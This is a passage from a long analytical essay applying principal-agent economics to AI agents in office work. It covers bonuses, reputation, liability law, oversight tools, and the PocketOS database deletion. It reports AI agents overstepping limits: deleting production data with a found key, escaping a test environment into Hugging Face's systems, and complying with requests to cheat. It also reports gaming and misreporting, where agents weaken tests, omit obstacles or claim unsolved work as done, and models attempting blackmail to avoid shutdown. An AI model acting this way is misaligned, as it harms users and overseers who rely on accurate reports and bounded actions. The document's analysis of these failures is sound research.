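The required b no longer depends on the agent's own error rate. With mistakes planted in 5% of drafts, b has to be about $222, an average of $10 per document. Past mistakes by the same system make good planted errors because they are hard to tell from real ones. Checkers who could tell the difference could save their effort for the planted errors.

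Yin and colleagues developed the method for data labelling, where people check thousands of small, similar items whose right answers the company can know in advance. The finance department produces only one revenue report a quarter, but it could deliberately count a contract on the wrong day in some of the monthly regional reports, as long as somebody corrects the error before the finance director reads them.

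## Pay, promotion and reputation

A bonus can keep a human checker attentive, but most office staff don't get a bonus for each document. Many of them work carefully because they want a raise or a better job next year. The revenue analyst had that reason to recheck the total on Wednesday night. An agent has no salary or career, so the manager needs to know how much careful work depends on the hope of a raise or a better job.

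### Working for next year's pay

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out how strong this motive is. Acemoglu (2024), in *Lecture 5*, gives a simple version with two periods, such as two years in a job. In each year:

output = ability + effort + noise

Nobody knows the worker's ability exactly, not even the worker, and only the worker sees the effort. The employer pays no bonus. Firms compete for staff, so each year's salary equals the output they expect. After the first year, firms see what the worker produced and revise their estimate of the worker's ability. The second year's salary depends on that estimate.

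Good output might be luck, so firms credit ability with only a share s of any surprise:

s = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise)

An extra unit of effort in the first year therefore raises the second year's salary by s. The worker values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, so the extra unit is worth δ × s today. If effort e costs the worker e²/2, the last unit costs e, and the worker stops where the two are equal:

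e = δ × s

With δ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, effort is 0.45. The efficient level is 1, where the last unit of effort adds as much in output as it adds in burden to the worker. Career concerns produce less than half of that effort because the reward comes a year late and employers attribute half of any extra output to luck.

Firms expect effort of 0.45 and subtract it before they judge ability, so it doesn't make a worker look more able. The worker still has to supply it, because someone who made no effort would produce 0.45 less than expected and look 0.225 less able. That would cost the worker about 0.20 in today's money and save only 0.10 in effort.

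In the second year, effort falls to zero because there is no third year to work for. Longer careers make the motive stronger at the start. With the same numbers but a three-year career, effort is 0.72 in the first year, 0.30 in the second and zero in the third. With a five-year career, it starts at 1.03, slightly above the efficient level. This motive is strongest for an analyst who is three weeks into a job.

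For an AI agent, both δ and s are at or near zero. The agent gets no pay this year or next, so δ is zero. The company pays the vendor, and the agent receives nothing after the session ends.

The share s also falls almost to zero, because every copy of the agent has the same ability. Jiang (2025) notes in *Module 3* that if the market already knows a worker's ability, effort falls to zero, since no result could change anyone's mind. Suppose customers have pooled the results of 1,000 similar jobs by one version of a model. With the numbers above, the next job gets a weight of 1 in 1,002. Even an agent that cared about next year's pay as much as the analyst does would have reason to put in only about 0.0009 units of effort.

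These zeros measure the incentive to work, not how much work gets done. Holmström assumed that effort is unpleasant, so a worker with no career prospects does nothing. An agent with no such prospects may still run dozens of checks, because its training made it likely to, and the customer pays for the computing.

The vendor, however, fits the theory fairly well, because its future sales depend on what customers think of its models. Jiang explains that career concerns last only if ability keeps changing, and each new version gives customers something new to learn about the vendor's ability.

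### Tips, threats and a promised promotion

Users can still promise an agent money, and some people believe that this works. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, put such claims to the test. (This is the same Ethan Mollick who calls directing agents a management problem.)

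They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Each one answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions:

- a tip of $1,000 for a correct answer
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report it to HR
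- a threat to kick a puppy
- a statement that the answer mattered to the user's career
- a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and could earn $1 billion
- an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it was right 100 times out of 100.

None of these reliably helped. With eight additions and five models, each set of questions gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt, and chance alone would make about two of them statistically significant at the 5% level. Five were significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions. So some effects were probably real, but they weren't the improvements a manager would want. The email made the two Gemini models worse on the engineering questions because they replied to it instead of answering. The only notable gain was on the same questions, where the cancer story raised Gemini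 2.0 Flash's score by nearly ten percentage points.

On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35. Much of this variation could be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score typically differs by about 14 points between two sets of 25 tries. Among nearly 8,000 comparisons on the science questions alone, chance would produce some differences of 36 points. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions a given prompt would help, so a user learns very little from seeing a tip seem to work once.

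Newer models gave the same result. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people try, such as counting the zeros in a grid. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment. Telling them to act as human participants made no difference. The models averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks, which left little room for a bonus to help, but payment had no consistent effect on the harder tasks either.

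Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each request sets off a fixed process. That is too strong for models that reason before they answer, since they can reason at more or less length, and an agent can also run more or fewer checks. Something like effort does vary, though promises of money don't seem to affect it.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a manager can discourage an agent more reliably than encourage it. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated how motivated they were to do various tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding tasks got high ratings and counting to a billion got low ones. When a model could choose between two tasks, promising it $1,000 for one made it more likely to pick that task. Once it was doing a task, though, encouragement and rewards had mixed effects on the work. Telling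 it that the task was pointless reliably led to shorter and worse answers, according to another AI model that graded them.

The experiment closest to office work concerns promotion. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had AI models play a senior associate at an audit firm, in twelve settings from four model families. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model gave its own estimate, one of four people told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence: the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. Some of the partner's messages also hinted at a career benefit, and some of the client's hinted at a job.

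The models often changed their estimates for the partner, the colleague and the outside reviewer, but in most settings not for the client. When the message included a career offer, they yielded less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. They may have learned from professional texts what such an offer means in auditing, and so treated it as a sign that someone was trying to buy an answer.

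The bonus in the cooperation game may also have worked as information. A manager can usually convey such information more clearly in the brief. These four experiments used short tasks, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a promised reward during a two-day assignment. Wang also tested an offer for changing an answer, which is different from a promotion for good work.

### When a bonus targets the wrong problem

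Profit shares, fines and bonuses work by appealing to a person's self-interest. Kolt writes that AI agents arguably have none, and quotes two legal scholars' view that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." He adds that incentives often target the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows how to serve them but chooses not to, whereas an AI customer-service agent that gives wrong information about an unusual case lacks the ability to handle it.

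The revenue report fits Kolt's account, since no bonus would have supplied the missing rule.

Kolt says only that the problem is "often" one of competence, and some failures don't seem to be. An agent that rigs a test after its user has forbidden it, or doesn't mention a missing file in its report, had the relevant facts. Self-interest in the ordinary sense still doesn't explain such behaviour. Training is a better place to look for the cause, because rewards there do shape what an agent does.

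### Rewards in training

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes two ways in which developers use rewards. In one, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and the model gets a reward for good ratings. In the other, the model gets a reward for each correct result on tasks that software can check, such as proofs or programs with tests. The reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model's parameters, so that whatever led to a high number becomes more likely, whether or not the model wants the reward.

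The developer can't be sure that the model will learn the intended lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed.

Employers have the same trouble with people. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another, such as universities that want good teaching but reward research. Acemoglu's examples include Soviet factories that made useless nails to meet targets for number or weight. Job-training centres whose funding depended on results reported a trainee's success at once, but delayed reporting a failure in case the trainee's result improved.

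Acemoglu uses a model with two kinds of effort to show why this happens even with conscientious workers. Take a builder whose customer can measure speed but won't discover the quality of the work for years. The builder puts effort m into speed and u into quality, and earns a bonus b for each unit of speed. One possible cost of this effort to the builder is:

½m² + ½u² + ½mu − u

The term ½mu means that effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. The final −u is the satisfaction of building something well. The builder chooses m and u to make bm minus this cost as large as possible, which gives:

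| Bonus for speed (b) | Effort on speed (m) | Effort on quality (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the largest bonus for speed, the builder works fast and neglects quality completely. A customer who cares a lot about quality should therefore offer a small bonus, or none.

In training, a passed test is like the builder's speed because software can measure it, but it is harder to measure whether the program does what its user wanted. If an agent can also earn the reward by weakening a test, training makes it more likely to do that too. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps crashing. The agent could find the fault, but it could also loosen the accuracy settings or remove the diagnostic that reports the problem. Either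 change would let the run finish, but the scientists would lose the evidence that something was wrong.

Unlike the builder's bonus, these rewards affect the agent during training, before the manager uses it. The manager can't withdraw a badly chosen reward, and only the developer can train the model again. But the manager's brief can make the problem worse or better. "The report is finished when the total matches the ledger" gives the agent a measurable target that it can reach by changing figures, so the better brief for the revenue report also told the agent to ask instead of adjusting the figures.

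People who apply principal-agent theory to AI disagree about how much harm this could do. An agency rent is what an agent gains because the principal can't fully monitor it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the theory gives no reason to expect enormous rents from AI systems. However, nearly all of the theory's models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an agent that earns its reward in a way nobody had thought of. Few cover an agent more capable than its principal. Modest rents in these models are therefore weak evidence about agents that find their own shortcuts.

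### What a good record belongs to

A good reputation gives people a reason to keep working well and helps others judge whose work to trust. An agent lacks that motive, but the information can still be useful. Customers who shared their results could know one version of an agent better than any employer knows an analyst, because many copies of that version do similar work. The large pool of results that made s tiny in Holmström's formula also makes the version's record more reliable.

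Suppose the finance manager's agent has produced 200 regional reports without a wrong total. If the agent and the work stay the same, the manager can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.5% (3 ÷ 200). The manager then has to decide whether it is still the same agent, which is hard because the record could belong to any of three things.

| What the record describes | What it helps to predict | What makes it out of date |
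|---|---|---|
| Model version | Skill at a general kind of task | A new version |
| Vendor | How well the company tests and corrects its models | A change of staff or priorities |
| Deployment: the model with its instructions, files, tools and permissions | Results on this company's reports | A change to any of its parts |

The 200 reports describe the deployment, and the vendor can replace its model overnight. The instructions and files would stay the same, but the model's skill may not. Newer models are usually better. Belotti and colleagues found that each new release beat the previous one of its type, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5. An average can also hide a change that matters, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to leave obstacles out of its reports. A manager who trusted the old version because its reports were candid would have had to establish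 that trust again.

People also change, but seldom overnight and in every office at once. An analyst back from a training course still remembers last quarter's mistake. Vendors often offer dated versions of a model, and the track record of a dated version stays valid for a company that keeps using it, until the vendor retires it. After an update, the vendor's reputation offers some reassurance, and trial tasks can replace part of the lost record.

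Reputation is even harder to assign when several agents work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that lets Claude improve its slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, send out cheap open-source agents and use a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, the FBI tells the household it has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which system approved the connection.

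Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI agent as a lasting unit with stable goals of its own. Rewards and reputation depend on thick identity, because a consequence that falls on a different AI gives the one that acted no reason to change.

In the chain of three agents that turned an early renewal into a forecast, the finance manager might mark down the second agent for its summary. That mark could apply to the agent's session, which is over, to the underlying model, which may also have run the other two agents, or to the handoff form. Only a mark against the form, which had no field for caveats, would help next quarter.

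### Giving an agent something to lose

If pay and reputation fail because an agent has nothing to lose, a company or government could try to give it something to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit that they lose if the work fails. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and appear in court. Each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so that others could tell which A-corp had acted.

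The argument is that an agent with almost any goal needs computing power to pursue it, so losing computing power is a setback whether or not the agent has feelings. The agents in charge of an A-corp would therefore avoid actions that cost it money, such as those that lead to damages, and would share control only with agents they could rely on to pursue the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. Over time, the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, which rewards and penalties could target.

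Nobody has tried this, and it has an awkward side. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own future might hide defects or resist being shut down. An example with money shows when hiding would pay. Suppose an agent discovers that last quarter's total was wrong. Admitting it costs the agent D. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and the agent then loses F. An agent that cares only about its resources will admit the mistake if:

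p × F > D

If D is $200 and the company finds one hidden mistake in ten, F has to be more than $2,000. An agent that owns only $1,000 can't lose that much. Staying silent costs it at most $100 on average, which is less than the $200 it would lose by admitting the mistake, so it keeps quiet. To make it admit the mistake, the company would have to find more than one hidden mistake in five. The company could also forgive mistakes that the agent admits, but then the stake would no longer penalise them.

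An agent without a stake has no such reason to keep quiet. It may still leave out a problem because of its training, as the missing-file tests showed, but a stake would add a financial motive. Kolt raises a similar objection by quoting the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that AI programs that cared about their own resources would recreate the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve.

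Arbel and colleagues argue that the conflict already exists. They say that AI systems pursue goals that differ from those of their users, and that in some experiments models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. On that view, a stake gives people influence over goals the systems already have. DeBardeleben replies, in effect, that most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that any continuity usually comes from the software around them.

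DeBardeleben's position is more convincing for the finance manager's agent. That agent starts fresh each session and mostly fails because it lacks a fact, so a deposit would bring new risks and do little to prevent those failures. The case for a stake would be stronger for agents that controlled money and ran for months with the same aims. An A-corp would be much more like an outside contractor. Contracts and reputation might influence it, but a manager who hired one would also have to consider what it could gain by hiding a mistake.

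## Accountability when the worker cannot be sanctioned

When the revenue total is wrong, the finance director asks the analyst what happened. The analyst has to explain, the director decides whether the explanation is good enough, and the analyst's next appraisal may suffer. This exchange fits a standard definition of accountability by Bovens, quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026). Under that definition, an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

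If the director asks an agent why it counted each contract on the day of signing, it will probably write a clear explanation, which the director can then judge. But unlike an employee, the agent faces no performance appraisal.

### What a person risks and a model doesn't

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". People who hold authority know that misusing it may change what others let them do later. An AI agent has no such expectation. If it does harm, engineers may retrain the model, take away its tools or shut it down, but these measures alter software after the harm is done, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

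In his example, an agent has to rescue a crashing physics simulation and can make the run finish by loosening a check. A scientist could loosen the same check just as easily, but would know that a colleague might notice and that the laboratory could investigate and restrict their authority. That knowledge is useful because the scientist has it before deciding whether to loosen the check.

The difference remains even with more capable models. An agent may correctly predict that loosening a check will hide a fault in the physics, and do it anyway because its instructions reward a finished run. According to DeBardeleben, better prediction can even help such an agent find a neater shortcut.

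He separates three things that people often treat as solutions to the same problem:

| | What it acts on | In the simulation example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the agent less likely to loosen the check |
| Accountability | The person who acts | A scientist leaves the check alone partly because loosening it could damage their career |
| Liability | The organisation that deploys or sells the agent | The laboratory or the vendor pays for the harm, so it has a reason to prevent it |

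An incident in July 2026 shows why the distinction matters. During an internal security test at OpenAI, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because this suggests that a better-aligned model is the whole answer. The agent was still pursuing the task it had been given. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had reduced its tendency to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed. The people who made those decisions can be held accountable for them.

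It is harder to say how much a manager loses when the worker has nothing at stake. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair. It also works only on someone who suspects they are doing something wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds that sanctions are only one use of accountability, whose broader purpose is learning, trust and better behaviour in future. It proposes research on agents that give accounts of their actions, demand accounts from others and use them to improve. However, a later session benefits only if the lesson is in its stored notes.

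### The autopilot objection

People hold the companies that make and use an autopilot accountable for what it does, not the autopilot itself, and the prospect of paying damages encourages those companies to be careful. If the same arrangement works for AI agents, a manager needn't care that the agent has nothing to lose.

DeBardeleben raises this objection and thinks it is partly right. He doesn't want to make the model a legal person or take blame away from the company that deploys it. He replies that the threat of liability can affect what an agent does only if the organisation responds by setting controls beforehand, such as a limit on which settings the agent may change. Otherwise, liability determines who pays after a failure, but not "what keeps this action from going through".

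A simple calculation shows when a company would pay for such a control. Suppose an agent has a probability p₀ of destroying customers' records in a given year, and an approval step would reduce this to p₁. The loss to customers would be L, the company expects to pay a share s of it, and the approval step costs B a year. A company that only wants to save money will add the step if:

(p₀ − p₁) × s × L > B

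If the step reduces the risk from 2% to 0.2% and the loss is $500,000, it prevents an average of $9,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having at a cost of $5,000. But a company that expects to pay only half of the damage would save just $4,500, so it will do without the step. Liability gives the company a financial reason to add the step only if s, the share of the damage it expects to pay, is above about 56%.

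So the objection is strongest where companies expect to pay for most of the harm and can estimate the risk. It is weaker where victims can't trace the harm, where the company is too small to pay, or where nobody has noticed the danger. A company can't estimate p₀ correctly if it doesn't know that its agent can delete the records.

### Where the law places responsibility

The law largely decides the size of s. In US law, a company can be liable in several ways for harm done by someone working for it, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider how these would apply to AI agents:

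- Negligent selection, if the company didn't take reasonable care in choosing the agent.
- Negligent supervision, if it didn't take reasonable care to monitor and control the agent.
- Vicarious liability, if the agent did wrong while acting within its job. The company can then be liable because of the relationship, without any carelessness of its own.

How much supervision counts as reasonable depends on the possible harm. An agent that designs a public library, selects the materials and orders them needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If an agent chooses other agents for parts of a job, Gabison and Xian think a bad choice would more likely count as negligent supervision by the principal.

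A victim could also sue the vendor. If a court treats the agent as a defective product, it will usually apply strict liability, which means the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it took care. If the court treats the agent as a service, it will usually ask whether the provider was careful. US courts still decide case by case whether software is a product or a service. Few courts have considered AI agents yet, so much of this analysis extends rules about employees and products to them.

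Swiss law imposes similar duties. Eckert (2026) writes in *Liability for AI* that a company must select an AI tool carefully, organise its use appropriately and monitor its output. These duties resemble the coordination tools, so a good brief and a record of who reviewed the work may also help a company show that it took care.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a cosmetic surgery business called Aesthetify responsible for false claims made by its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told people that the two doctors in charge were specialists in aesthetic medicine and in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they didn't hold. A consumer organisation sued, and the court ordered the company to stop making the claims. It ruled that a chatbot is part of the business and not a "third party", and that the company would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot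 only on accurate data. The judgment wasn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that a 2024 Canadian decision rejected a similar defence, and that no comparable US case appeared to have been decided by June 2026. In another German case that month, a Munich court treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own statements. ASIS International reports that the court did not consider a warning to check the answers sufficient, and that Google planned to appeal. These cases all concern what an AI system told people. An agent that deletes a file or sends a payment raises harder questions about who authorised what.

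Some US states have settled by statute whether a company can defend itself by blaming AI. Since 2024, Utah has barred companies accused of breaking its consumer protection laws from arguing that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act, a rule now in section 13-77-102 of the *Utah Code*. In 2026 the legislature passed a similar rule for libel and slander in *S.B. 256*.

California's AB 316 is broader. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil cases, it bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other defences, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. In the calculation above, the statute raises s by removing one defence, but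 s stays below 100% because a careful company can still win.

Britain may not need a new statute to decide who is liable when AI causes harm. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that courts can extend existing tort law to AI step by step.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database.

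*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access key it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

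The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

He also asked the agent why it had done it, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this as a confession. The reply meets the first part of Bovens's definition well, since the agent gave a full account and made no excuses. It is weaker evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action. One of the rules the agent quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, so it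 didn't literally cover deleting a volume.

Crane mostly blamed the companies. He accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that didn't work. He accused Railway of letting a single command destroy a volume without confirmation, storing backups beside the original data, and issuing keys with unlimited power. Railway accepted part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that narrower keys existed, but its setup process didn't make clear which one to choose. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* adds that even the narrowest key could delete volumes within its environment, and faults PocketOS for leaving such a key where an agent could find it.

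Crane had created and stored the key, and Railway had given that key the power to delete everything, but neither had meant the agent to have that power. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April. It also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, delayed backup deletions in the same way, and promised to make the scope of each key clearer. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

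DeBardeleben's argument fits this case fairly well. A human engineer who found a powerful key in an unrelated file would probably have hesitated to use it, because a mistake could get them fired. But fear of being fired doesn't stop someone who is sure that a deletion is harmless, and from its own account, the agent seems to have made that kind of mistake. The 48-hour delay would have limited the damage whether or not the one making the deletion feared the consequences.

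The case also supports both sides of the autopilot objection. Railway had customers to lose, and it fixed the fault within days without a court order. But the fix came after the deletion, even though Railway had already built the same safeguard for its dashboard. The fix also protects only Railway's customers.

### The person who gives the orders

The threat of sanctions restrains managers as well as workers. In the org-chart experiment, some managers took less responsibility for errors when the drafter was an "AI employee". Delegating to a machine may also make people more willing to ask for something dishonest, according to *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025).

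They used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest report of these rolls earned 35 cents and a report of all sixes earned 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it, with one of three ways of instructing the program:

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
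|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose a dataset that was honest, cheated sometimes or always reported six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same.

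Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad people feel about cheating under each kind of instruction. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing that this is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. But part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. The results also held when the researchers compared reported totals, but careless settings would have raised those too. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to explain this way, because participants who gave rules had to write out each lie themselves.

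People who direct AI agents usually write instructions in ordinary language. When 390 participants did this for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from machines than from people. In a second task, participants had to declare earnings that carried a 35% tax for the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines in this task, telling them to declare an average of 83% of the income, compared with 85% for human agents.

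Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to follow instructions. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

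A company that replaces a junior analyst with an agent may therefore lose a check on the manager. Suppose the finance manager asks for a sale to appear a month early so that the quarter looks strong. The analyst might refuse, or at least ask for the request in writing, whereas an agent may comply. An instruction such as "present revenue as favourably as you can" resembles the dial, since the manager never has to say which figure should change. A brief that states how to count each contract makes it harder for the manager to ask for a false report without realising it.

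Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse, and its bad effects predate AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating to AI made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick those who gave away the least.

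Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about fairness helped little with three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the participant's message. A manager who wants the model to cheat won't write that ban, so the company would have to add it automatically, as the researchers did.

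## What managers use in place of the missing tools

A company can't cut an agent's pay or pass it over for promotion, but it still needs what those tools provide. It needs careful work, a basis for trusting that work, some protection against reckless steps and someone to answer for the result. Most of the substitutes are ordinary management practices, and several are much older than AI. (Learning on the job has its own partial substitute in context files and stored memory.)

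| Function | Human tool | Substitute | Evidence that it works | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Pay and promotion | A model that suits the job, and acceptance tests that are hard to pass without doing the work | Moderate: models differ widely on the same work, and people check more when checking is easy | Quality that nobody can test |
| Track record | Reputation | Trial tasks from the company's own work, repeated at each model change | Moderate: Epoch AI's trials separated two models that its benchmark index could not | Rare failures and unfamiliar work |
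| Deterrence | Fear of sanctions | Permissions matched to what people can undo, approval before irreversible steps, and logs | Limited: individual cases, such as the deletion at PocketOS | Harm from permitted actions, such as reporting a wrong total |
| Scrutiny | Colleagues who might notice | A second process with different information and the power to stop the first | Thin: experience in other industries and a few descriptions of working systems | Blind spots that both processes share |
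| Responsibility | Accountability | A named person with the time, knowledge and authority to refuse the work | Thin: mostly frameworks, surveys and interviews | Work that the named person can't judge |

### Choosing a model and testing its work

How carefully an agent works depends on its training, which a manager can't change. Instead of motivating the agent, a manager can choose a model that is careful at the kind of work needed. An overall ranking is a poor guide to this. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Newer versions of both models have since come out, so a manager would have to look up the comparison again.

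The manager also needs acceptance tests that an agent can't easily pass without doing the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design job on which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the job. The Center also built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

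An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the task is done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives figures from 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside test.

The revenue report also needs a harder test than "the total matches the ledger". After the agent has delivered, the manager can pick some contracts at random and work out their revenue by hand. The agent can't prepare for a sample that nobody has drawn yet. If a share w of the contracts is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

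1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

A sample of 20 contracts has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong contract if one in ten is wrong, but only a 4% chance if one in 500 is. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a wrong rule, which affects many contracts, but likely to miss a rare exception.

Making checks easier seems to help. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites, people were less likely to accept wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or when a mistake would cost more. Like most research on human oversight, these experiments didn't involve agents that work for hours, so the effect may differ for long reports.

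### Trial tasks instead of a reputation

An employer who can't rely on references can give a candidate a piece of real work to do. Epoch AI does the same with models by testing them on its staff's own tasks, and these tests are the best evidence for any of the substitutes. Hong and colleagues report that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% of the standard for employees.

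The November round shows why the trial has to be repeated. Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 was then 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that tested only in October would have thought the two vendors' models were equally good at this work, which was no longer true a month later.

Past quarters on the finance manager's shared drive make good trial tasks, because their totals are known and checking an agent's answer takes a minute. The manager has to remove the finished reports first, or the agent may copy them. The trials should include awkward quarters, such as one with large refunds or a contract with no end date. It also helps to hold back a quarter or two until the end, because a manager who keeps rewriting the instructions until the agent passes may have fitted them to the quarters already tried.

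A few trials can rule out a bad agent but can't establish that an agent is very reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nine successes in 10 trials and 90 in 100 both give a 90% success rate, but with very different precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 10 trials and from about 83% to 94% for 100.

### Permissions, approvals and logs

Permissions can make a reckless step impossible, so unlike the fear of sanctions, they work even when the worker has nothing to lose. The usual advice is to base them on whether people can undo an action. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on trades, deletions and external emails than on drafts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Neither source measures how much harm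 such limits prevent.

Some teams report already using rules of this kind. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can read files and edit the user's own workflow and data folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else and to submit each job. Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lets agents restart a service without asking but requires confirmation each time for operations such as deleting a code branch.

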